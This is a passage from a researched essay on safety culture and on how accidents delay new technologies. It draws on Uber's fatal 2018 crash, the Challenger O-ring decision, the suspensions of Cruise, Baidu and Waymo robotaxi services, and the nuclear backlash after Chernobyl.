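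Like other companies, Uber measured its progress partly by how far its cars drove without human help. In a safety report that Business Insider quotes, Uber acknowledged that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives", because drivers might feel pressure not to take control even when they should. Measuring progress by distance makes testing more dangerous and less informative, since a driver who lets the software continue through a near miss makes it look better than it is. Former employees also said that Uber paid bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not the testing had been careful. Uber replied that only a few people had received these bonuses and that it had ended them.

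The clearest warning came from Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation. On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, he emailed Uber's executives and lawyers that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He wrote that the safety driver's poor behaviour usually caused the accidents and that several drivers appeared not to have been properly vetted or trained. He asked Uber to put two people in each car again (The Verge, 2018). *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that The Information, which published the email, checked his claims with current and former employees.

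Five days was too short to show that the executives would have ignored Miller's email. But they could have discovered the problem without it, because the cameras had been recording it for months. Even Templeton, in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, puts the primary blame on supervision. Levandowski cannot be directly responsible for the decision to use one person per car, because Uber had fired him months earlier. But Jeong reports that he had once texted Uber's previous chief executive that they should "take all the shortcuts we can find".

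After the crash, Uber set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. It also installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber expected a complete safety management system to take four to five years, but resumed road testing before the system was complete.

These reforms did not make Uber a leader in the field. In a 2020 email that The Information obtained and Slashdot quotes, a manager in the unit told Khosrowshahi that the car struggled with simple routes and that the unit had long failed to make meaningful progress. The new caution may have slowed the work, or the earlier rush may have left poor software that took years to repair. Fortune (2018) described another possible cause: many engineers were already leaving before the crash. Uber's history therefore can't show how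 much time a better safety culture would have saved.

### How NASA came to accept a failing seal

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how an organisation can gradually come to accept a dangerous fault, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. It begins when a part does not behave as designed but causes no disaster. Engineers examine the problem and find a reason to consider the risk acceptable. The next flight succeeds, which seems to confirm their judgment, so they treat the new behaviour as normal and judge the next deviation against it.

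The space shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, which the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, sealed with pairs of rubber O-rings. In the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. The seal had still held, and NASA continued flying. When erosion appeared again in 1984, tests suggested that a ring about a quarter of an inch thick could lose almost a tenth of an inch and still seal. These results gave engineers a limit for damage that the design had not allowed.

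The damage then got worse. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that hot gas had blown past a primary ring towards its backup. On a flight that April, a primary ring failed completely and the backup was partly eroded. NASA formally restricted launches in response, but then officially waived the restriction, under its own rules, for every flight that followed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the erosion was a sign of something wrong, and that there was no margin of safety just because it hadn't gone all the way through a ring.

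On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. They wanted a temperature of at least 53°F, the lowest at which the rings had flown. NASA managers challenged their evidence, partly because gas had also blown past a ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion and then approved the launch over their engineers' objections. The engineers had mainly compared flights on which damage occurred. When the commission later included the undamaged flights, it found a much clearer pattern, with damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

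Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. The shuttle did not fly again until 29 September 1988, 32 months later. The managers could have waited for warmer weather, probably for no more than a few days. Redesigning the joint would have taken far longer, but NASA could have started earlier and restricted flights to warm days while the work continued. NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and never flew as many in a year again.

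Vaughan argued that schedule pressure had become part of ordinary work, and that people followed procedures under which the damage already counted as acceptable. She rejected the common explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. The commission blamed individual decisions more directly, concluding that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Replacing a manager may stop someone from overruling engineers, as the commission described, but it won't help if the engineers themselves have come to regard the damage as normal.

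NASA later made a similar mistake with insulating foam, which broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the spacecraft on many flights. Managers came to treat the damage mainly as a repair problem. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia, and NASA grounded the fleet for almost 30 months. NASA had far more formal safety reviews than Uber, so adding procedures doesn't guarantee a good safety culture.

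### Does safety work reduce output?

The best experimental evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (*Science*, 2012) studied inspections by California's workplace safety agency. Inspectors often visit a workplace because of a recent accident or complaint, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the inspection from the effect of whatever prompted it. But the agency also inspected some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. Levine and colleagues compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for a random inspection but not chosen.

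Relative to the other workplaces, the inspected ones saw injury rates fall 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries fall 26 percent. Levine and colleagues found no detectable effect on sales, employment, credit ratings or survival. This is good evidence that the inspections did not seriously damage businesses, but a study of 818 workplaces could miss a small loss of output.

Later studies support the effect on injuries. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a federal programme that also chose some workplaces at random, and estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent. Ling Li and Perry Singleton (2019), an independent team, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that made a federal inspection more likely. They found fewer injuries that kept people off work or restricted their duties, but only in the following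 year, and no effect on other injuries.

Neither follow-up confirms that safety work leaves output unchanged, and evidence from coal mining suggests it can reduce output. Gautam Gowrisankaran and colleagues (2015) found that after a mining disaster, nearby mines had fewer accidents but also became less productive. The two results may be compatible, because an inspector may find cheap repairs that a company has neglected, while a mine that has already made them may have to slow down to become any safer.

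Uber could have improved safety at little expense, for example by reviewing its existing recordings. But sales at a Californian workplace are a poor guide to how quickly a developer solves a new technical problem, and an inspector with a list of familiar hazards might not find an unfamiliar software fault. Although the studies undermine the claim that safety always reduces output, they don't show that more safety work would make a self-driving car arrive sooner.

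### Reviews that cause delay without reducing harm

Levandowski complained to Page that some of the team seemed "afraid to ship". He may have been unfair to his colleagues, but organisations can be too cautious, and delaying a safety improvement can harm people.

American regulators interrupted one such improvement in 2007. Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, had worked with intensive care units in Michigan to reduce infections from the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Staff followed a short checklist that included washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported that infections fell by up to 66 percent over 18 months. The federal office that protects research subjects objected that the hospitals were doing research without proper ethical review or consent. Johns Hopkins stopped the study and postponed plans to extend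 it to other states. The office reversed its position in February 2008, after public criticism.

Consent rules exist because researchers have harmed people in experiments, but in this case the rules delayed hygiene measures that doctors already recommended. We can't tell how many people died because of the interruption, since hospitals could still use the checklist on their own. The checklist may also have achieved less than it appeared to in Michigan, because there was no comparison group. When England ran a similar programme, infections also fell in units that had not yet joined.

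Companies create the same problem when they send decisions to people who know too little to improve them. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim studied such approvals using surveys of software teams from the DORA research programme. Teams that needed permission from an outside manager or committee released changes less often and took longer to deliver them, and their releases failed just as often as other teams' did. An outsider may not understand the software well enough to find a fault, and waiting for permission encourages teams to combine many changes into one large, riskier release. Review by a colleague who knows the software, supported by automatic tests, worked better.

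The association may arise partly because companies with more dangerous or complicated software are more likely to require outside approval. A review that catches one fatal fault in 1,000 releases could also be well worth the delay for a carmaker, but a survey of ordinary software teams would be unlikely to detect the improvement.

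## What accidents have cost self-driving programmes in time

Self-driving programmes have stopped after a death, after a serious injury and after incidents that hurt nobody. The length of these stoppages gives a first measure of the delay that an accident causes, which is D in the formula for net time gained. The table compares six stoppages, beginning with the one at Uber after its test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018.

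| Programme and date | Harm | Who stopped it | Length of stoppage | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | One death | Uber, then Arizona's governor | Nine months until limited tests resumed; no driverless service ever opened | A few paused briefly, most continued |
| Cruise, October 2023 | One serious injury | California, then Cruise in other states | Driverless service never resumed; General Motors stopped funding it after 13 months | California briefly held up a Waymo expansion |
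| Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025 | No known injuries, one ambulance delayed | Waymo, at the mayor's demand | About a day | None known |
| Baidu, Wuhan, March 2026 | No reported injuries | Baidu, during an official investigation | Four months, then a partial return | China froze new licences for about three months |
| Waymo freeways, May 2026 | No reported injuries | Waymo | About ten weeks | None known |
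| Waymo freeways, November 2026 | No reported injuries | California, then Waymo in other states | No end reported by early December 2026 | None known |

An injury doesn't always lead to a stoppage. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Two federal agencies opened investigations, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, but Waymo kept its service running. *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron) describes an earlier federal investigation into 22 reports of Waymo cars colliding or behaving oddly, which ended after the company updated its software. The table therefore shows how long stoppages last, but not how often accidents cause them.

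### Uber

Uber stopped road tests in every city. A week later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had welcomed the company in 2016, suspended its permission to test there. Uber closed its Arizona operation in May 2018 and laid off about 300 people. It resumed self-driving tests on 20 December, nine months after the crash, with permission from Pennsylvania. The cars drove only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, in daylight and dry weather, with two trained people in each.

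The delay was at least nine months, because Uber never opened the driverless service that its staff had been under pressure to start by the end of 2018.

Investors still thought the unit was valuable. In April 2019 Toyota, SoftBank and the parts maker Denso agreed to put $1 billion into it, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in a deal that valued the unit at about $4 billion. Uber received shares instead of cash and invested $400 million in Aurora. The crash may explain some of the fall in value, but the pandemic had cut Uber's income and the company was getting rid of expensive projects. According to one manager, its cars were also still struggling with simple routes in 2020.

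Aurora focused on trucks and began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025. It plans to have another 200 driverless trucks operating by the end of 2026, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Some of the Uber engineers' work may have contributed to those trucks. If so, self-driving technology was set back less than Uber was.

### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

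Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, before they met officials from the city, the California DMV and NHTSA. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate those meetings, found that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also showed journalists a video that ended before the car pulled over.

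The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV had known about the first impact for three weeks without acting, so either the dragging or Cruise's failure to mention it must have prompted the suspension. Because the DMV acted on both at once, we can't tell how long a company that had disclosed the dragging would have lost its permits.

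Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The lawyers, whom Cruise was paying, didn't find that the company had set out to deceive anyone. Federal prosecutors took a harsher view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

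Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and about 900 employees, a quarter of its workforce. It restarted self-driving tests with safety drivers in the Phoenix area in May 2024, about seven months after the suspension. On 10 December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016.

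General Motors gave two reasons for ending the programme: the time and money it would take to expand the service, and growing competition. Cruise had been losing large sums for years, so the crash was not the only cause of either problem. But while Cruise was off the road, Waymo kept adding customers, and Cruise had to pay its engineers without earning any fares. The programme might have closed anyway, but the crash probably made it close sooner.

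### Baidu and China's licence freeze

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 cars from Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, suddenly stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Some passengers were stuck in fast-moving traffic, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). One passenger said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). There were no collisions or injuries, according to EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026).

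Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. In April, three national agencies called in officials from every city with robotaxis or self-driving trials and told them to review safety. The government also stopped issuing licences, so no company could add robotaxis to its fleet, start a new test project or expand to another city, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

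The freeze limited growth, but rivals could keep running the cars they already had. Pony AI said its services in four cities were operating normally and that preparations for two more were on schedule. A company that could use the time to prepare may therefore have lost less than the full three months.

Regulators finished their review in late June and by 23 July had begun issuing licences again, but only in some cities. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Baidu's cars reappeared in Wuhan in July, some with safety drivers, and by early August customers could order rides in three districts. In early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), the service still kept to simpler suburban roads and avoided the busy centre, and some customers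 in one of the reopened districts waited a long time without getting a car.

Baidu hardly slowed down outside China. It began road tests in London in late July, and on 20 August Baidu (2026) announced that Uber customers in Dubai could hail its driverless cars.

China had already frozen licences once without any accident. Regulators stopped approvals for several months from late 2024 to calm Wuhan residents, who had protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work. Concern about jobs may also account for some of the second freeze, which followed the Wuhan outage. The Straits Times reports that the government was weighing public anger over jobs lost to AI as well as safety.

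### Waymo's freeway suspensions

Waymo had aimed to drive on freeways since 2009 but didn't offer the public driverless freeway rides until 12 November 2025. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025) quoted Mykel Kochenderfer, who directs an intelligent systems laboratory at Stanford University, warning at the time that an early freeway accident "could really delay the deployment of these systems". Waymo had to stop twice in the following year, though it had no such accident.

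Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. Federal records listed 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. In some of them, the cars drove past signs saying that a ramp was closed. Waymo suspended freeway rides on 19 May 2026. It also paused its Atlanta service, where an empty car had stopped in floodwater. In June it recalled 3,871 of its automated driving systems because cars using them could enter a closed construction zone "and continue driving at speed" (NHTSA, 2026). For a company that owns its fleet, a recall mostly means changing the software. Waymo had not yet finished the fix, so it kept the cars off freeways.

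Waymo resumed freeway rides in Phoenix at the end of July, about ten weeks after they had stopped, with other cities to follow (KJZZ, 2026). The company told reporters it had updated the software and was resuming service everywhere, "including areas with construction" (Gizmodo). In August it expanded its service area in the Bay Area, Sacramento and San Diego.

The repair didn't work well enough. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes, and another three on 9 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, where people could have been working. The next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and one officer had to swerve in front of it, as Potter describes. A video of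 this spread widely.

California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, one day before the first anniversary of the service, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere else. The company recalled its fleet again on 19 November, this time 4,488 vehicles. It said it was still working on the repair and gave no date for resuming freeway rides. California will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can deal reliably with construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

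Waymo is usually cited as a careful developer, and its suspensions show that even careful developers may have to halt service. But the company may have become less careful as it grew. Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026) noted that Waymo, after years of slow growth, had sped up its expansion as Tesla and Amazon's Zoox pushed into the market. Dave Cortese, a state senator from the Bay Area, had complained in 2025 that its ambition to scale up quickly was "risking the ultimate tragedy". Waymo's return to construction zones in July, with a repair that turned out to be inadequate, seems to fit Cortese's description better than the company's reputation. Waymo could test the new software on freeways with safety drivers, but it isn't clear how much of this testing it did before July.

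The suspensions were narrower than Uber's or Cruise's. Waymo still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*. In early December it also let teenagers in six more cities ride alone. But losing freeways hurts the business. Koopman told The New York Times that Waymo needs them to reach airports, which he called a "huge fraction of the value they can unlock" (quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). Without freeways, rides also take longer and may cost more compared with Uber or Lyft, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

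### What makes a stoppage long

Among these cases, the amount of harm poorly predicts the length of a stoppage. Uber took nine months to resume supervised testing after a death, and Cruise took about seven after a serious injury, roughly as one would expect. But Baidu lost four months in its largest Chinese market after an incident that injured nobody. California had also suspended a driverless permit over a crash without injuries in 2021, when a Pony AI test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont.

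Candour seems to matter more. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in 2025 that she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety. Cruise's experience supports part of this, because its silence about the dragging was one of the DMV's two grounds for the suspension and led to a criminal penalty.

Two similar failures, in San Francisco and Wuhan, also seem to support it at first. In December 2025 a substation fire blacked out much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped at the dead traffic lights because the remote staff who advise them couldn't keep up with the requests. City officials later counted almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and staff had to remove about 60 cars by hand, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*. Waymo halted the service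 when the mayor demanded it, restarted the next day and published an explanation within the week. Baidu's cars returned four months after the Wuhan outage, and the company had still not publicly explained it.

Candour can't be the whole explanation, though. The blackout was an external problem that ended when the power returned, while Baidu had to find a fault in its own system. Baidu may also have told officials much more than it told the public. If so, openness with the regulator is what helps a company restart, and the public may learn very little.

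When a company repeats a fault, regulators have less reason to accept its next assurance, even if nobody was hurt. In May, Waymo chose to stop its freeway service and decided when to restart it. It was still running freeway rides on 9 November, four days after the Burlingame incident, and stopped only when the DMV intervened. The DMV said that earlier corrective measures had failed, and it now decides when Waymo may return to California's freeways. NHTSA is also investigating whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the violations came after the company said it had fixed the problem.

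How much a regulator can stop after an accident depends on its legal powers. California requires permits for driverless cars and can withdraw them at once. Tesla's Autopilot, which was in use in several fatal crashes, is legally a driver-assistance system, so it had no such permit to withdraw. China's national agencies could hold back every company in the country over one company's fault. California's DMV has authority only within the state, and Cruise and Waymo each chose to stop in other states.

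Repairs also take time, and this can be the main cause of delay when the company is cooperating. Waymo's first freeway suspension lasted until the company had written an update it trusted. The second could last much longer if the construction-zone fault is hard to repair, even if the regulator considers Waymo honest.

### How much time rivals lost

Few companies stopped testing after the Tempe crash; Waymo and Cruise, for example, continued. Toyota paused its American road tests, saying it was concerned about the emotional effect on its test drivers. Nvidia, which supplied computers for Uber's cars, paused its own tests. Boston asked two local companies, nuTonomy and Optimus Ride, to stop testing, and let them resume within weeks.

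Regulators and investors didn't turn against the industry either. California's rules allowing tests with nobody in the car took effect on 2 April 2018, two weeks after Herzberg's death, and Waymo received the first permit that October. SoftBank and Honda together promised Cruise about $5 billion that year. A bill in Congress to allow many more driverless cars on American roads did fail at the end of 2018. The crash gave its opponents an argument, but some senators had already been blocking it.

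The industry was nevertheless years late. Cruise had planned to open a driverless service in 2019, and Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that year that the industry had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive. Technical difficulty explains the delay much better than the Tempe crash does. No regulator stopped Tesla's programme after the Autopilot deaths. Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but the company only began carrying passengers without a human monitor in 2026. Waymo didn't stop after Tempe either, but it took 16 years from the start of its project to offer the public freeway rides, and its cars then had trouble with traffic cones.

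The crash may still have caused some delay that nobody announced. Engineers at other companies read the investigators' findings, and some may have kept safety drivers in their cars longer as a result. That would have delayed driverless service, but it might also have prevented a second death and a second stoppage.

The Cruise crash affected Waymo more directly, but only briefly. In January 2024 Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, to let it expand to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco. Commission staff suspended the request for further review at a time of growing hostility to robotaxis after accidents involving Cruise and Waymo, according to Money.ro's *California a suspendat o cerere a Waymo de extindere a serviciilor sale*. Ferra.ru's *Роботакси Waymo столкнулись с противодействием властей Калифорнии* reported that David Canepa,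 a county official, welcomed the extra time to discuss safety problems. The commission approved the expansion on 1 March, six weeks after Waymo applied. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

Rivals also kept growing while Waymo was off the freeways. Tesla had 42 self-driving vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, and it opened a service in San Antonio two days before California's ban, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Waymo added 771 vehicles in Texas over roughly the same six months. Kara Kockelman, an engineer at the University of Texas who studies the cars, says the companies chose the state partly because of its permissive rules. American companies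 that lose access to roads in one state can put more cars in another, which was harder for Chinese companies to do during the national freeze.

The longest visible delay to rivals in these cases was therefore China's freeze, at about three months, far less than the 20 years that David Groves of RAND feared. In the formula's second example, the shortcuts lost 1.2 months on average. With a D of three months instead of 24, the expected delay would fall to 0.9 months and the shortcuts would gain 5.1 months. Spillover of the size seen so far would rarely make risk-taking slower for the technology as a whole, unless rework had already used up most of the time saved.

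That result is unreliable for two reasons. It leaves out the loss of a competitor, since Cruise might have pushed Waymo to expand faster or served cities that Waymo hasn't reached. It also assumes that the shortcuts save time, but Uber's and Cruise's programmes both ended before they delivered anything, so they contributed little to an earlier date. The developers that had the accidents lost far more time than their rivals, which should discourage a company from taking risks even if it cares only about its own progress.

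The sample also contains no disaster. Nobody knows how regulators would respond if a driverless car killed several schoolchildren, or if one bad update caused crashes in many cities on the same day. Even a very unlikely event like that could greatly raise the average delay.

### What the public will accept

Americans became more afraid of self-driving cars after the Tempe crash, but the change didn't last. AAA, the motoring organisation, found that 78 percent of American drivers were afraid to ride in one in early 2017 and 63 percent at the end of that year. The figure rose to 73 percent in April 2018, a month after Herzberg's death. A Tesla driver using Autopilot had also died in California in March, so the rise can't be due to Uber alone. The figure was still 71 percent in January 2019, and had fallen to about 55 percent by 2022. AAA changed its questions over the years and reported unsure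 drivers separately, so the later figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

The same surveys show no rise in fear after the Cruise crash. The share who were afraid had already jumped to 68 percent in early 2023, months before the crash. It was 66 percent in early 2024, three months after the crash, and 61 percent by 2025. National opinion seems to respond to news about the technology over a long period, and a single accident doesn't change it predictably.

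Surveys also suggest that people want the cars to be much safer than human drivers. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three experiments with 4,566 participants and identifies two causes. Most people believe they drive better than average, so a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. Someone who thinks she has half as many crashes as the average driver would expect to be less safe in any car that didn't also halve the average crash rate. People also trust a machine less than a human with the same record, so they want it to be safer still. Shariff and colleagues tried to correct these biases and found them very hard to change.

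Their result weakens the case for introducing the cars early, because many people who think they drive better than average would refuse to ride in a car that only just met RAND's 10 percent threshold. Few people would then use the cars after an early launch, and the benefits would still arrive late. Shariff and colleagues suggest that companies may be wrong to emphasise safety so heavily when they promote the cars.

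In a survey in Tianjin, China, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) found that respondents would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Waymo claims 82 percent fewer injury crashes, which would make its cars about five and a half times as safe, though for injuries and not for deaths. Bryan Reimer of MIT thinks even that kind of margin may be too small for a large expansion, and told Sataua that the cars have "gotta be magnitudes safer".

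People's survey answers are a weak guide to what they will do once driverless cars are on their street. In San Francisco, support for the cars rose even though a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and Waymos have blocked fire engines. GrowSF, a local political group that favours the technology, found that 44 percent of the city's voters supported driverless cars in September 2023, just before the Cruise crash, and 67 percent did in July 2025. By then, many of those voters had ridden in a Waymo or knew someone who had.

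## Political backlash after accidents in nuclear power and medicine

Nuclear power is a better guide than self-driving cars to how long a severe backlash might last. Reactors generated about a third of Europe's electricity in 1990 but only about 15 percent in 2026, according to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026). Many people blame this decline on the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. In medicine, a faulty polio vaccine paralysed well over 100 Americans in 1955, but doctors were giving polio vaccine again within weeks.

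### How an accident can stop projects

A backlash usually begins with news coverage that frightens the public. Opponents, some of whom may have campaigned for years, use the fear to pressure politicians. Governments then impose new rules or investors withdraw their money, and developers start fewer projects and abandon some they have begun. The process can stop at any point, for instance if the fear fades before legislators pass a law.

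After Chernobyl, the share of people in Finland with a positive view of nuclear power fell from 35 to 22 percent, and the share with a negative view rose from 32 to 44 percent. In Sweden, *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) compared municipalities and found that people in places with more radioactive fallout were more likely to vote for the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. The study adjusted for what voters had thought of nuclear power before the accident. Because the weather largely determined where the fallout landed, this is good evidence that the accident itself changed votes.

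Italy turned against nuclear power in about 18 months. After a huge demonstration in October 1986, the government stopped work on a reactor site at Montalto di Castro. Almost 80 percent of voters then took the anti-nuclear side in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed all its nuclear plants over the following years. But *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) raises the suspicion that politicians took the opportunity to end the programme because they knew it already faced insurmountable obstacles.

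Nuclear projects are vulnerable to a backlash for a long time. The average reactor takes almost seven and a half years from the start of construction to commercial operation (Poberejsky and Gex 2024, *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*). If regulators change the safety requirements during those years, the owner may have to rebuild finished work while paying interest on billions of dollars.

### The 389 missing reactors

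Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, tried to estimate how many reactors the world lost because of Chernobyl. They used International Atomic Energy Agency records for 34 countries, which had 363 operating reactors in 1985, 294 of them in democracies. For each country they calculated the yearly change in the number of operating reactors, and then compared the years before and after the accident. After it, the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year:

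0.301 reactors × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389 reactors

Growth slowed mostly in the 15 democracies, where it fell by about 0.7 reactors a year per country. Growth hardly changed in the other countries, although the researchers found a fall there too when they controlled for national income.

The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 70 to 710 reactors, based on its published standard error. Adjusting for income more than doubles the estimated slowdown, and the same multiplication then gives about 880 reactors.

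It also assumes that countries would otherwise have kept adding reactors at the old rate for 38 years. That seems unlikely, because demand for electricity in rich countries was growing much more slowly than planners expected. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 could have generated the electricity Americans were using by then, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

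The timing is a more serious problem. Makarin and colleagues count operating reactors, not new orders, and growth in that count fell immediately after Chernobyl. Most reactors due to open in the late 1980s were already under construction by then, so a collapse in orders after the accident should have reduced openings mainly in the 1990s. The immediate drop must have come from something else, such as delays to half-built reactors, closures of old ones, or a fall in orders years earlier.

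*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the study, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Such delays would be consistent with a backlash, but a fall in orders before the 1986 accident would not. The 2024 paper is a preliminary draft, and Makarin notes in *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress* that a major revision is coming.

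### Opponents who used the fear

Makarin and colleagues also investigated whether businesses and unions that depended on fossil fuels took advantage of the accident. They studied donations to members of the US Congress by 381 fossil-fuel companies. They estimate that these donations rose by about 40 percent relative to those of other companies in the 1986 election cycle, but the percentage is unreliable because most companies gave nothing in most cycles. It is clearer that the share of fossil-fuel companies giving anything rose by about four percentage points, again relative to other companies.

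Fossil-fuel donations also became more closely linked to votes in Congress after Chernobyl. Before the accident, members who received more of this money were no less likely to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards, the same members cast fewer pro-nuclear votes and more anti-nuclear ones when they received more, especially when the vote was close. The donations may have changed their minds, or companies may have given to members who were already turning against nuclear power.

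Newspaper coverage also changed after the accident. The researchers collected articles from the three largest dailies in each state and used ChatGPT to classify them. Fossil-fuel companies didn't buy more advertising afterward, but papers that already relied more on these companies published more anti-nuclear articles than other papers, roughly a fifth more for each doubling of their share of a paper's advertising. Editors may have wanted to please advertisers, though papers in coal or oil regions may also have had readers who disliked nuclear power.

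In Britain, Labour members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions each gave about one and a half more anti-nuclear speeches a year after Chernobyl than would otherwise be expected. The average member of Parliament gave about one every four years. A long miners' strike had failed the year before the accident, and the Conservative government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal. Members with other union sponsors showed no such increase, and the miners' members didn't start talking more about hospitals or clean water, so a general concern for public safety doesn't explain the change. The increase began in 1987, months after the news coverage had faded.

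These findings are good evidence that organised opponents can keep a backlash going after the public has lost interest, but they don't show how many reactors the opponents stopped. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, and the American study doesn't connect any vote to a cancelled plant. Qian reports that growth in nuclear power slowed more in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Those countries had stronger coal and oil lobbies, but they also had cheaper alternatives to nuclear power, so lobbying may not explain the difference.

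Environmental groups were at least as important as the fossil-fuel industry in the public campaign against nuclear power. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how American protesters learned reactor engineering and regulatory law to fight individual plants well before any major accident. They were ready to use an accident in their campaign when one happened.

### How the study reaches 318 million life-years

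Nuclear plants replace power stations that burn coal and gas, whose smoke shortens lives. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the missing reactors cost 318 million life-years worldwide, where a life-year is one year of one person's life. They arrived at this figure in several steps:

- They used satellite images from 2001 to 2020 to measure haze over the city nearest each nuclear plant. Leaving out China, haze was about a fifth lower once the plant was operating.
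- They converted the haze into fine-particle pollution with a formula from NASA.
- They converted the pollution into life expectancy with the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index.
- They multiplied the gain by the number of people living in the affected areas, which gave 816,058 life-years per plant, and then multiplied that by 389.

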